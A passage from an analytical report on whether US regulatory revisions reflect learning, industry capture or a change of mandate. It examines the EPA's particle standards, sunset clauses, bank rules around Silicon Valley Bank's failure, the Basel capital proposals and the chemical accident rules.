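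In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to complete a "thorough review" of its air-quality standards every five years. A review has four main steps:

1. EPA scientists compile an *integrated science assessment*, a survey of research on the pollutant's effects up to a cutoff date.
2. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, seven experts from outside the agency, checks the assessment.
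3. EPA staff write a *policy assessment*, which relates the science to possible levels of the standard. The committee comments on this too and recommends whether to change the standard.
4. The EPA's administrator, a presidential appointee, sets the standard through notice and comment. The administrator may reject the committee's advice but has to explain any important difference.

The EPA administrator must choose the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the administrator may not consider cost in making that choice. Costs are considered later, when the EPA designates the areas that exceed the limit and states plan how to clean them up.

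This procedure makes several of the six questions easier to answer. The EPA publishes a dated document at each step, so an outsider can see which studies were new, what the advisers thought of them, and where the administrator disagreed. The statute also meets Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, a definition of the public interest that stays the same when the government changes.

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Still, its reviews have tightened some standards and relaxed others. The particle standards are a good example of adaptive revision, because the agency changed what it measures. It first regulated all suspended particles, with visible black smoke in mind, then only those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, because studies had linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness.

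### From 12 to 9 micrograms, and an attempt to go back

Since 2012 the annual limit for fine particles had been 12 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). During the next review, which ended in 2020, the EPA changed who took part. In October 2018 it disbanded a panel of particle-pollution specialists that had been advising the seven-member committee. In 2019 the committee, most of whose members the Trump administration had by then appointed, asked the EPA to bring the panel back or appoint a similar one. The EPA instead gave the committee a pool of consultants to question in writing.

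The committee could not agree on the annual limit. Members who wanted to keep it at 12 µg/m³ stressed how uncertain the link between fine particles and deaths remained, according to *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Members who wanted a lower limit pointed to studies that had found such links where the average level was already below 12. The EPA administrator, Andrew Wheeler, kept the limit in December 2020.

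The disbanded specialists had met on their own in 2019 and recommended a limit between 8 and 10. By dismissing them, the EPA removed advice that would probably have gone against its later decision. This is a serious mark against the review, but it doesn't show that industry asked for the dismissal, which an accusation of capture would require.

The Biden administration also replaced the advisers, dismissing the whole committee in March 2021 and later appointing a new one along with a new specialist panel. Biden had already ordered the agency to review the 2020 decision. In May 2022 the EPA published a supplement to its science assessment, covering studies published since the previous cutoff. Everyone on the new committee agreed that 12 was too high. Most recommended a limit of 8 to 10, and the others 10 to 11. In 2024 the administrator, Michael Regan, set the limit at 9.

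Both the evidence and the people weighing it had changed, but the court's account allows us to partly separate the two. Some of the new studies controlled better for other causes of illness. One found harm among people exposed to a long-term average of 9.3 µg/m³. Regan also read the studies differently from Wheeler. Wheeler had averaged the mean concentrations from the American studies based on air monitors and noted that the result, 13.5, was above the existing limit. Regan took the lowest average in any key study that had found harm, 9.3, and set the limit a little below it.

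These methods respond very differently to new evidence. Suppose Wheeler had ten studies with a mean of 13.5 (an invented figure). Adding an eleventh at 9.3 would lower the mean to 13.1, which is still above 12, but would lower the minimum to 9.3. The new study would probably have changed nothing under Wheeler's method, while Regan's would probably have lowered the limit even without it, since some studies available in 2020 had already found harm at averages below 12. The new evidence helps explain why Regan chose 9 rather than 10 or 11, but the decision to go below 12 at all seems to owe at least as much to the change of method. The EPA had already used Regan's method for earlier standards, though, and the courts had upheld it several times.

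Two people served on the committee in both rounds. One of them wanted to keep the limit at 12 µg/m³ the first time, but judged it inadequate the second time in light of the latest evidence. This is only one case, and new colleagues may have influenced the adviser. But it is better evidence of learning than the votes of newcomers, whom an administration could have picked for views they already held.

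After President Trump returned to office in 2025, the EPA announced that it was revisiting the limit, which it called a major obstacle to permits. Industry groups and several states were challenging the 2024 rule in court, and the EPA twice told the judges that it intended to write a replacement. In November 2025 it asked them to strike down the rule instead. Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that this would have rescinded the rule without notice and comment.

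The EPA made legal and cost arguments but offered no new evidence about health. It argued that the 2022 supplement fell short of the "thorough review" the Act requires, and that Regan should have considered costs. The industry groups had made the same arguments, but that barely helps to distinguish yielding to industry from a change of mandate, because a government elected to deregulate would probably have adopted them too. The administration presented the change as its own policy, which favours the mandate explanation. In *State Farm*, however, Rehnquist allowed a new administration to reappraise rules only within the limits set by Congress, and Congress had excluded cost from this decision.

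On June 26, 2026 the court unanimously refused the EPA's request and upheld the limit of 9. It held that the Act requires a thorough review every five years but lets the agency revise a standard between those reviews without doing another, because requiring a full review each time would keep the agency from responding promptly to new science. The court also said that the evidence could have supported other limits. It never ruled on Wheeler's decision, because it had suspended that case in 2021 at the EPA's request. So the judgment shows that Regan gave adequate reasons for 9, but it can't show that he was right and Wheeler wrong.

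Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says in *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule* (2026) that the ruling lets administrations of both parties upend standards "without fully understanding the science or considering costs." The complaint about science has some force, because an agency that can reopen a standard at any time, using the studies it considers most relevant, can more easily reach the answer a new president wants. In its ruling, the court replied that anyone may object during the comment period that the agency has overlooked a study, and that the agency must still give reasons. After the decision, the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the present EPA could use the same freedom.

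Jones (2026) reports in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* that the limit of 9 was still in force on November 17, 2026, with the Supreme Court petitions pending. Putting it into practice has taken another lawsuit, because the EPA missed its deadline for designating the areas that exceed the limit. The agency wanted another year and a half, according to Guillén (2026) in *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations*. In July a federal judge in California gave it until February 6, 2027. In October the agency told the states how it would proceed, but said it did not think the standard should take effect.

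Some of the remaining decisions will be hard to interpret. Jones describes concerns that a type of air monitor common in the South and East reads too high, and states may ask the EPA to exclude biased data. Correcting a faulty instrument is learning, but it would also spare some counties from having to clean up their air. A good check is whether the EPA corrects every monitor of that type or only those in counties just above the limit.

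The 2020 decision came out of the regular review, while the 2024 decision came between reviews but drew on newer evidence. We therefore can't tell from the schedule alone which revision was the adaptive one, though the schedule did produce the documents needed to compare them.

### When a rule ends unless someone renews it

A rule with a review clause stays in force unchanged if officials skip the review. EU laws, including the AI Act, often contain such clauses, and the European Parliament's research service keeps lists of them to follow up late or missing evaluations. The European Court of Auditors found in 2018 that many clauses were unclear about what the Commission had to produce and when. If the Commission proposes to amend a law before the evaluation is ready, it needs other evidence to support any claim that it has learned from experience.

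A sunset clause puts more pressure on officials, because the rule ends if they do nothing. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates are useful when legislators face uncertainty, since they can see how a law works before deciding whether to keep it. But an expiry date also shifts the burden of assembling a majority from opponents who want to repeal the law to supporters who want to keep it.

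An expiry date can make a law much less likely to survive, even when opinions about it stay the same. Suppose that a law needs the agreement of two legislative chambers and a president, and that each independently has an 80% chance of favouring it. If the law is permanent, repeal requires all three to oppose it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If it is about to expire, renewal requires all three to support it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An industry that wants the law gone then needs to persuade only one of the three to do nothing. Nobody has to give a reason for letting the law lapse, so it can be harder to tell whether lawmakers were learning or yielding to industry than it would be after a repeal.

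The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. Colorado's AI legislation, for instance, puts an expiry date on firms' right to cure a violation before facing a penalty. If legislators do nothing, the law becomes stricter, so the firms have to argue for an extension.

An expiry date does not guarantee learning. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply a rule for a limited time to some places or firms so that officials can compare the results with those elsewhere. A law that applies to everyone until it expires provides no such comparison. Legislators may also accept a sunset clause just to get a controversial law passed, and may have no plan for evaluating it.

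American states have the longest experience with sunset reviews. Colorado adopted the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. They wanted to abolish agencies and licensing boards that had outlived their purpose, but several later suspended or repealed these laws because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), found only eight cases in 40 years of a state ending its licensing of an occupation.

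Licensing is the kind of regulation Stigler had in mind, because it keeps competitors out. When a licensing law comes up for renewal, licence holders have a strong reason to defend it. A safety rule whose benefits are spread over millions of people may have no such defenders. If that difference holds generally, expiry dates would tend to preserve the rules that protect an industry and remove those that protect the public from it, even if legislators applied the dates to every rule alike.

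### Expiry dates for thousands of rules at once

The US Department of Health and Human Services tried to apply expiry dates to nearly all its regulations, about 18,000 by its own count. It published the proposal on November 4, 2020, the day after the presidential election, and the final rule on January 19, 2021, the day before President Biden took office. Most regulations would have expired unless the department assessed them within ten years of issuing them or, for older ones, within five years of the new rule taking effect.

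The department had a real fault to correct. A 1980 statute requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses, and the department admitted that it had often failed to do so. McCray and colleagues' six unconfirmed review cycles suggest that this failure is common. Supporters of the rule could reasonably say that officials who had ignored this duty for 40 years would take it seriously only if skipping a review had a consequence.

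But if the department ran out of time to assess a rule, patients and consumers could have lost it even though nobody had found it to be faulty. A later administration that disliked a rule could also have let it lapse by assigning too few staff to the assessments. Any reporting duties in the rule would have ended with it, leaving less data to judge whether its expiry did harm. One narrower remedy was to publish a list of overdue reviews and let affected people sue to enforce the deadlines.

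A group of local governments, tribal organisations and health charities sued in March 2021. The new administration postponed the rule before it took effect and withdrew it in May 2022, saying that its predecessor had underestimated the work involved and the harm that expiring regulations could do. No regulation had expired by then, so the withdrawal could not be based on experience with the rule in operation. Both the withdrawal and the original rule are better described as changes of mandate, each supported by a new estimate of costs.

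President Trump revived the idea for energy regulations in an executive order of April 9, 2025. He told agencies including the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write expiry dates into many of their regulations, as far as the law allowed. Existing rules would end a year after the agency inserted the date, and new ones after at most five years. An agency could extend a rule after taking public comments on its costs and benefits and finding it worth keeping.

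The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission responded in October 2025 with a *direct final rule*, which takes effect without a prior round of comments unless someone files a significant objection. Agencies normally use such rules for changes they expect nobody to dispute. An agency can use one to attach expiry dates to dozens of regulations without examining what any of them does, whereas *State Farm* required a reasoned analysis for rescinding a single regulation. An agency that lets a regulation lapse will probably have to persuade a court that its reasons for adopting the expiry date also justify ending that particular regulation.

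## US bank rules before and after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Congress and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018 and 2019. Unlike the expiry dates for health regulations, which never took effect and so had no effects to observe, the looser bank rules were in force when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve then calculated how SVB would have measured up under the old rules, a comparison governments rarely make after revising rules. People still disagree about whether the looser rules caused the failure and why officials adopted them.

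### Capital, liquidity and stress tests

A bank pays for its loans and bonds partly with money it owes to depositors and other lenders, and partly with its owners' money, called *capital*. If it has assets of $100 and deposits of $90, its capital is $10, so it can lose $10 and still repay its depositors. Regulators set minimum capital as a share of *risk-weighted* assets, in which a dollar lent to a company counts for more than a dollar lent to the US government. The measure they watch most closely is *common equity tier 1*, which is mainly shareholders' money.

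*Liquidity* is the ability to pay out cash on demand. A bank with plenty of capital can still fail if depositors withdraw money faster than it can sell its assets. The *liquidity coverage ratio* divides a bank's easily sold assets by the cash it expects to lose in 30 days of stress, and the full version of the rule requires a ratio of at least 100%. In a *stress test*, the regulator or the bank estimates the bank's losses in an imagined recession. The Federal Reserve uses its own tests to set an extra capital buffer for each large bank.

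Rising interest rates can damage a bank's capital and liquidity. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. A bank that holds the bond for ten years gets its $100 back, but if it has to sell now to pay depositors, it loses about $20. Many American banks are allowed to leave such losses out of their regulatory capital until they sell the bonds.

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

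After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress told the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. The *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018) raised that threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion, but it now had to justify doing so.

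Supporters of the change argued that mid-sized banks mostly took deposits and made ordinary loans, that the failure of one would not endanger the financial system, and that compliance took money and staff away from lending. Some of the support came from people with no obvious reason to please the banks. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who had led the tightening of bank rules after the crisis, said in 2014 that $100 billion might be a better threshold than $50 billion. His view is some evidence of learning, since he had watched the rule in operation, but it supports a smaller change than the one Congress made.

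A threshold in fixed dollars also becomes stricter as the economy grows, which is a real fault. The US economy grew by about 37% between 2010 and 2018, before adjusting for inflation. Raising the $50 billion threshold to match would have brought it to about $69 billion, so growth accounts for roughly a tenth of the increase to $250 billion. Supporters had to defend the rest by arguing that banks of this size posed little risk.

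Banks and their trade associations lobbied for years for a higher threshold. In 2015, SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise it. SVB then had about $40 billion in assets and was growing towards the threshold. Becker argued that SVB was low-risk and that stricter rules would divert resources from lending to young companies. He later sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB, though its directors have no part in supervising banks. It is hard to tell whether the law would have been different without him, because dozens of banks wanted the same thing.

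Politics had changed too. President Trump had campaigned against the post-crisis legislation, which fits a change of mandate. But the law also had "substantial bipartisan support," according to Woodall, Eitel and colleagues in *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*, and 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted for it. Legislators passed the bill after the Congressional Budget Office had told them, in a public estimate, that it would slightly raise the chance of a large bank failing.

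### The Federal Reserve's own choices in 2019

The statute left many details to regulators. In October 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted its *tailoring rules*, which sorted large banks into four categories by size and other signs of risk. *Opening Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Randal K. Quarles* (2019) describes the aim as tying requirements more closely to risk without compromising the banking system's resilience. Regulatory Report's *Fed adopts three rules* (2019) records a 4–1 vote, with Michelle Bowman, then a governor, in the majority.

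The dissenter, Lael Brainard, had supported relief for small banks and voted for the changes that the statute required. But in *Statement by Governor Lael Brainard* (2019) she objected that the rules went "beyond what is required by law" and weakened safeguards that a full economic cycle had not yet tested. By her figures, banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets would together no longer have to hold $167 billion in liquid assets, and the next size group would have to hold $34 billion less. She also opposed letting banks with $250 billion to $700 billion exclude unrealised losses on securities from their capital. She had already warned in *Statement on Proposals to Modify Enhanced Prudential Standards for Large Banking Organizations* (2018) that the drafts went further than the statute.

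Brainard's dissent makes it possible to separate Congress's decision from the Federal Reserve's. An election and a vote in Congress can explain what the statute required, but they explain less well the changes the Federal Reserve made beyond it. Her point that the safeguards were still untested also counts against calling those changes learning. Officials could have learned about compliance costs, but they could hardly have observed how the rules performed in a downturn that had not happened, and they needed both to weigh the rules' costs against their benefits.

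### The run on the bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Its customers had so much cash that 94% of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 limit of federal insurance. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began to withdraw their money.

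On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's bank regulator closed the bank that day.

Michael Barr, who had replaced Quarles as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision in 2022, led a review published seven weeks after SVB failed. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from that review listed management's failures first. SVB had failed its own liquidity tests, removed its protection against rising interest rates, and changed its assumptions so that its risks looked smaller. Supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was, and when they did find problems, they failed to make the bank fix them quickly. By the Federal Reserve's count, the bank still had 31 open supervisory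 findings at the end of 2022.

The review also blamed the looser rules and a softer style of supervision. It found that policy changes had raised the burden of proof on supervisors and that staff had been reluctant to apply large-bank standards early. The claim about style is hard to test, much harder than the claims about the rules, because it concerns what staff felt able to do. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the financial blog bankregblog, called the review's most interesting conclusions "also the most nebulous."

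### Which dropped requirements would have bound SVB?

The Federal Reserve compared SVB's figures with the requirements it would have faced without the 2018 statute, the tailoring rules and related changes.

| Requirement dropped or delayed | What the figures show | Would SVB have fallen short? |
|---|---|---|
| Full liquidity coverage ratio of 100% | About 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 | Yes, by about $8 billion and then $14 billion |
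| Stable funding over one year | Above 100% | No |
| Unrealised losses on some bonds counted in capital | Common equity tier 1 falls from 12.1% to 10.4% | No, since the minimum with its buffer was 7% |
| Leverage ratio of 3%, ignoring risk weights | Above 3% | No |
| Federal Reserve stress test from 2020 instead of 2024 | Never run | Unknown |

The old rules would clearly have mattered for liquidity. Under the full liquidity ratio, SVB would have been below the required 100% in every month from March 2022, and at 73% that September. The full ratio would have applied only because the bank had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure, a test that regulators themselves had written into their rules and then replaced in 2019. SVB would have passed the milder ratio, set at 70%, every month. Most of the $167 billion in Brainard's dissent concerned a milder ratio of this kind, so the largest number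 in her dissent probably wasn't the one that mattered for SVB.

Meeting the full liquidity coverage ratio would not have given SVB enough cash to survive the run. A $14 billion shortfall left the bank at 83% of the requirement, which implies that full compliance required about $80 billion in liquid assets. The ratio is designed to cover a month of stress, but depositors had withdrawn or were expected to withdraw about $140 billion in two days.

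The capital rule would also have left out most of SVB's bond losses. It would have deducted about $1.9 billion from capital for losses on bonds that SVB classed as available for sale. But SVB had classed most of its bonds as held to maturity, and those had lost about $15 billion in value, more than the bank's $13.7 billion of common equity tier 1. Neither the old rules nor the new ones deducted that loss from capital.

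The stress tests are harder to judge. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years combined recession with low interest rates, whereas SVB was vulnerable to high ones. The old rules would also have required SVB to run its own tests, with scenarios suited to its weaknesses. It had run annual tests until the 2018 statute ended the requirement. SVB changed its assumptions elsewhere when it disliked the results, and it might have done the same in these tests, though supervisors would have been checking its work.

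The old rules therefore probably would not have stopped the run once it had begun, but they could have made a run less likely. A bank that had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter would have been under pressure in the spring of 2022, when it could still raise capital calmly and sell bonds at smaller losses. The review says that higher requirements "may not have prevented" the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. It also notes that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the stricter rules, in which case the strongest part of the argument would not hold.

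The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, disputes the blame the review puts on the 2018 reform and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises. Higher rates explain why the bonds lost value, but not why SVB failed when most banks facing the same rates survived. Both managers and supervisors could have changed SVB's mix of uninsured deposits and unprotected long-term bonds.

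### A second review with a different emphasis

Bowman thought from the start that the Federal Reserve should not investigate itself. In October 2023 she said that regulators should get data from an outside review before responding to the failures, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). After becoming head of supervision in 2025, she commissioned such a review from Starling, a consulting firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says that the 2023 review had an "expedited timeframe" and a limited scope.

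Starling's preliminary findings came out in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Liezel Once, 2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022. Examiners believed that doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong. Bowman said that the tailoring mandate had not caused the delays. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), a second interim review found that staff did take substantial action, but that it didn't work because authority was divided between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks.

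Both reviews therefore blame supervision. The finding about tailoring concerns only why supervisors were slow, not whether SVB would have held more liquid assets under the old rules. If examiners did hesitate to use their judgement, that strengthens the case for a fixed ratio, because a bank at 73% is in breach whether or not an examiner feels confident.

Each review came from an office with an interest in the result. Barr wanted stricter rules and found fault with his predecessor's looser ones, while Bowman had voted for the looser ones. In a June 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Democratic senators objected to Starling's ties to Quarles, and American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* confirms that Quarles had done work for Starling. Such ties are a reason to check the findings, but they don't make the findings wrong. Outsiders can check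 Barr's review because it includes its calculations and caveats. The Federal Reserve had not released Starling's full report when Bowman presented the findings. By then she had already cut the supervision division by about 30%, although in 2023 she had wanted an outside review to come before any regulatory response.

### Judging a revision by its outcome

If SVB would have survived under the old rules, then loosening them did harm, but that doesn't show that the banks had captured the officials who loosened them. A reasonable risk can turn out badly, and officials may give way to an industry without any harm following. If interest rates had stayed low, SVB might still be in business, and officials would have made the 2019 decision for the same reasons.

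One bank failure, or a few years without one, is weak evidence of whether looser rules raised risk and no evidence of why officials changed them. In an invented example, looser rules double the annual chance of failure at each of 20 mid-sized banks from 0.5% to 1%. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in four years rises from 33% to 55%. An observer who began with even odds that the rules had doubled the risk should move only to about 63% after a failure, and to about 40% after four years without one. Real bank failures tend to cluster, which makes one episode even less informative.

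What officials knew when they decided is better evidence. Brainard had warned publicly that trouble at banks of this size usually began with liquidity problems, and that unrealised losses had undermined confidence in the last crisis. Both problems appeared at SVB, which supports her judgement over her colleagues', though she was not predicting this bank's failure or this rise in interest rates. Showing capture would require evidence that the majority dismissed her warning for the banks' sake, and a vote by officials who openly favoured lighter rules doesn't show that.

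The 2019 rules did well on one of the six questions, whether a change keeps the data that could show it was a mistake. They still required banks like SVB to report their liquidity to the Federal Reserve every month. Without those reports, nobody could have calculated the 91% and 83% figures.

### The Basel endgame from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, four months after SVB failed, American regulators proposed much stricter capital rules for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Most of the draft came from the last reforms to the post-crisis capital standards, which the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, had agreed on in 2017. American bankers called the adoption of these reforms the *Basel endgame*. The draft would have raised capital requirements by about 16% overall and about 19% for the eight largest banks. Bowman and another Federal Reserve governor, Christopher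 Waller, voted against it.

Trade associations paid for television advertisements against the draft, prepared to sue, and argued that it would make loans more expensive. Nearly all the comments on the draft raised concerns. In October 2023, the agencies began collecting more data from banks to estimate the draft's effects. This conceded part of the critics' case, because regulators usually want such data before they propose a rule.

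In September 2024 Barr announced a softer plan that would raise requirements for the largest banks by about 9%. The Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, supported the changes and said he had been involved in them, Regulatory Report noted. The same officials were in charge and there had been no election between the two plans, so a change of mandate can't explain the revision. Learning and lobbying are both possible explanations, and the best way to weigh them is to examine the individual changes.

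#### Changes that answered a fault in the draft

The draft's treatment of mortgages had a documented weakness. It set risk weights 20 percentage points above the international standard, and critics said that the agencies had shown no loss data to justify the difference. For a loan covering 95% of a home's price, the weight would have risen from the existing 50% to 70%, so a bank lending $300,000 at a capital ratio of 10% would have needed $21,000 of capital instead of $15,000. Two civil rights organisations, the NAACP and the National Urban League, joined lenders in objecting, because buyers with small deposits would have paid most. In November 2023 the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, publicly acknowledged the concerns about mortgages. Barr's plan lowered the weights.

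Another change corrected what looks like an oversight. Banks invest in renewable energy projects in return for tax credits, and the draft would have quadrupled the risk weight on many of these investments by removing a general exception. It kept the old treatment for community-development projects but not for energy projects. Barr proposed a lower weight because the investments carried little risk. Both banks and wind and solar developers had asked for this change, and it did little beyond fixing the problem.

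#### Changes that did not

Barr's plan also exempted banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets from most of the new requirements. SVB had been in that group, and no new evidence had shown such banks to be safer than the agencies thought in 2023. The exemption is therefore easier to explain as a judgement about costs, or as a concession to regional banks, than as a response to new evidence. But Barr still required these banks to count unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities in their capital. This requirement was the part of the draft most closely connected to SVB's failure, and keeping it suggests that the exemption was not just a response to lobbying.

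The size of the overall cut is the least well explained part of the plan. Correcting the mortgage weights and a few others does not explain why the increase for the largest banks should be 9% rather than 12% or 6%. Barr set out the plan in a speech and the agencies never issued it as a draft rule, so outsiders could see the direction of each change but had no legal text or full analysis to test it against.

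#### The 2026 proposals

Donald Trump won the election that November, and Barr gave up his supervisory post early in 2025. On March 19, 2026, the agencies issued three new proposals, which formally rescind the 2023 framework, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). RegAlert's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) says that overall capital may "modestly decrease" while staying well above its level before the 2007–2009 crisis.

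| Version | Head of supervision | Effect on capital requirements | What the agencies published |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 draft | Barr | About 19% higher for the eight largest banks | A full draft with an estimate of its effects |
| September 2024 plan | Barr | About 9% higher for the same banks | A speech |
| March 2026 proposals | Bowman | A modest decrease overall | Three full drafts, open to comment until June 18 |

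Part of the new package has a technical justification. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets currently calculate their capital requirements in two ways, and the proposal would replace these with one, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). Using one method saves work but need not lower capital, since regulators could set the requirements at any level. They therefore need to justify separately the decision to turn an increase into a decrease. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomes the change, and the agencies say that requirements should match risk more closely.

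The change of administration explains this reversal better than new evidence does. Bowman opposed the 2023 draft before the industry began campaigning against it, so the campaign can't have changed her mind. She gained the power to act on her view because Trump nominated her and the Senate confirmed her. In February 2025, Trump also extended White House review to the Federal Reserve's regulation of banks, though not to its interest-rate decisions. The industry may still have influenced her appointment or the content of the 2026 proposals, but its support for the proposals is weak evidence of either. Unlike the 2024 plan, the 2026 proposals went through notice and comment, so anyone could challenge the estimates.

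By early December 2026 the rules were still not final. Bowman told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). One useful check of the final text will be whether it requires banks of SVB's size to count unrealised losses, as both of Barr's versions did.

The Federal Reserve has already changed its stress tests. On September 30 it voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios annually (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks had complained for years that their requirements jumped from one test to the next, and in December 2024 they sued over the secrecy of the models. Averaging reduces the jumps without lowering requirements in the long run. If a bank's test-based buffer would be 3% one year and 5% the next,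 it holds 4% in the second year. But if the rise to 5% reflects a real increase in risk, the bank is one percentage point short when it needs the capital. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but it also lets banks choose assets whose risks the models underestimate.

The Federal Reserve is also preparing to adjust the dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years for inflation and economic growth. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks hope for this kind of indexing. It would keep thresholds from becoming stricter every year, as the original $50 billion threshold did, without Congress having to revisit them. But indexing also preserves the starting threshold. A $250 billion threshold that grows with the economy would permanently keep a bank of SVB's size below it, and the reasons for indexing do not justify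 starting at $250 billion.

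## US chemical safety rules and the courts' test for delay

Since 2017 the EPA has reversed direction on two sets of chemical rules each time the presidency has changed party. One set covers accidents at chemical plants, and the other sets out how the EPA decides whether a chemical is dangerous. Opponents challenged many of the changes in court.

### The legal standard for changing course

In *State Farm*, the 1983 airbag case, the Supreme Court held that an agency must meet the same standard when it rescinds a rule as when it adopts one. The agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found support its choice. A decision is arbitrary if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

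The Court refined this standard in 2009 in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not penalised broadcasters for a single unscripted swear word. It changed that policy in 2004 and later applied the new policy to two award shows on Fox. The Court sided with the FCC, five to four. It held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change, stay within its statute and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not show that these reasons are better than the old ones. The agency must explain itself more fully if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

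Suppose an agency found that a safety check would cost $10 million a year and prevent four deaths. If the statute lets officials weigh costs, a new administration can decide that $10 million is too much and explain why. If the new administration instead says that the check would prevent no deaths, it has to explain what was wrong with the earlier finding.

### The explosion in West, Texas, and the 2017 rule

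Since 1996 the EPA's Risk Management Program has required plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards, take steps to prevent accidents and file a plan with the agency. In April 2013 a fire at a fertilizer business in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them first responders. President Obama ordered a review of the program that August. According to *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*, a 2018 decision by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, the EPA's request for ideas drew more than 100,000 responses. One was a 50-page letter from the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal body that investigates chemical accidents.

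The EPA published the new rule on January 13, 2017, a week before Obama left office. Plants would have to investigate accidents more thoroughly, hire outside auditors after some of them, coordinate with local emergency services and give the public more information. In three industries they would also have to assess whether safer technology was practicable. The EPA gave plants until 2018 to meet the coordination requirements and until 2021 to meet most of the others.

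The evidence for the rule was uneven. The EPA could cite a series of fatal accidents and what investigators found at each, but it could not estimate how many accidents the rule would prevent. It put the damage from accidents at $274.7 million a year and the cost of its draft at $131.2 million, so the rule would have had to prevent about 48% of that damage to cover its cost. The EPA noted, however, that its damage figure left out emergency response, lost productivity and harm to the environment. The West explosion was also an imperfect example, because the chemical that exploded, ammonium nitrate, wasn't on the program's list and the 2017 rule didn't add it.

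### Three delays in five months

The EPA first delayed the rule, along with 29 others, on January 26, 2017. The delay to this rule was one week. The new White House had told agencies to postpone rules that had not yet taken effect. No company had yet petitioned the new administration about this rule, so the first delay is a clear case of a change of mandate.

The later delays are harder to classify. A coalition of industry groups asked the EPA on February 28 to reconsider the rule, and a group of states did the same. About two weeks later the EPA agreed and suspended the rule for 90 days. In June it postponed the rule another 20 months, to February 2019. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, and two other industry groups also challenged the rule in court, according to Earthjustice's *Opening Brief on Challenge to EPA's Delay of the Chemical Disaster Rule*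 (2017).

Officials did learn one new fact in May 2016, two days before the comment period on the draft closed, when federal investigators announced that somebody had started the West fire deliberately. The EPA cited the timing of this finding as one reason for the delay. A rule about preventing accidents might well need rethinking if the fire that prompted it was arson.

Community groups, a steelworkers' union and several states sued. In August 2018 the court struck down the 20-month delay, on two separate grounds.

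The first reason was that the Clean Air Act did not allow the delay. The Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for at most three months while reconsidering it. The EPA argued that it could delay the rule longer under its general power to set effective dates for accident rules. The judges replied that an agency can't use a general power to escape a specific limit. They also said the EPA's use of this power "makes a mockery of the statute," because Congress had granted it so that plants would comply as soon as practicable.

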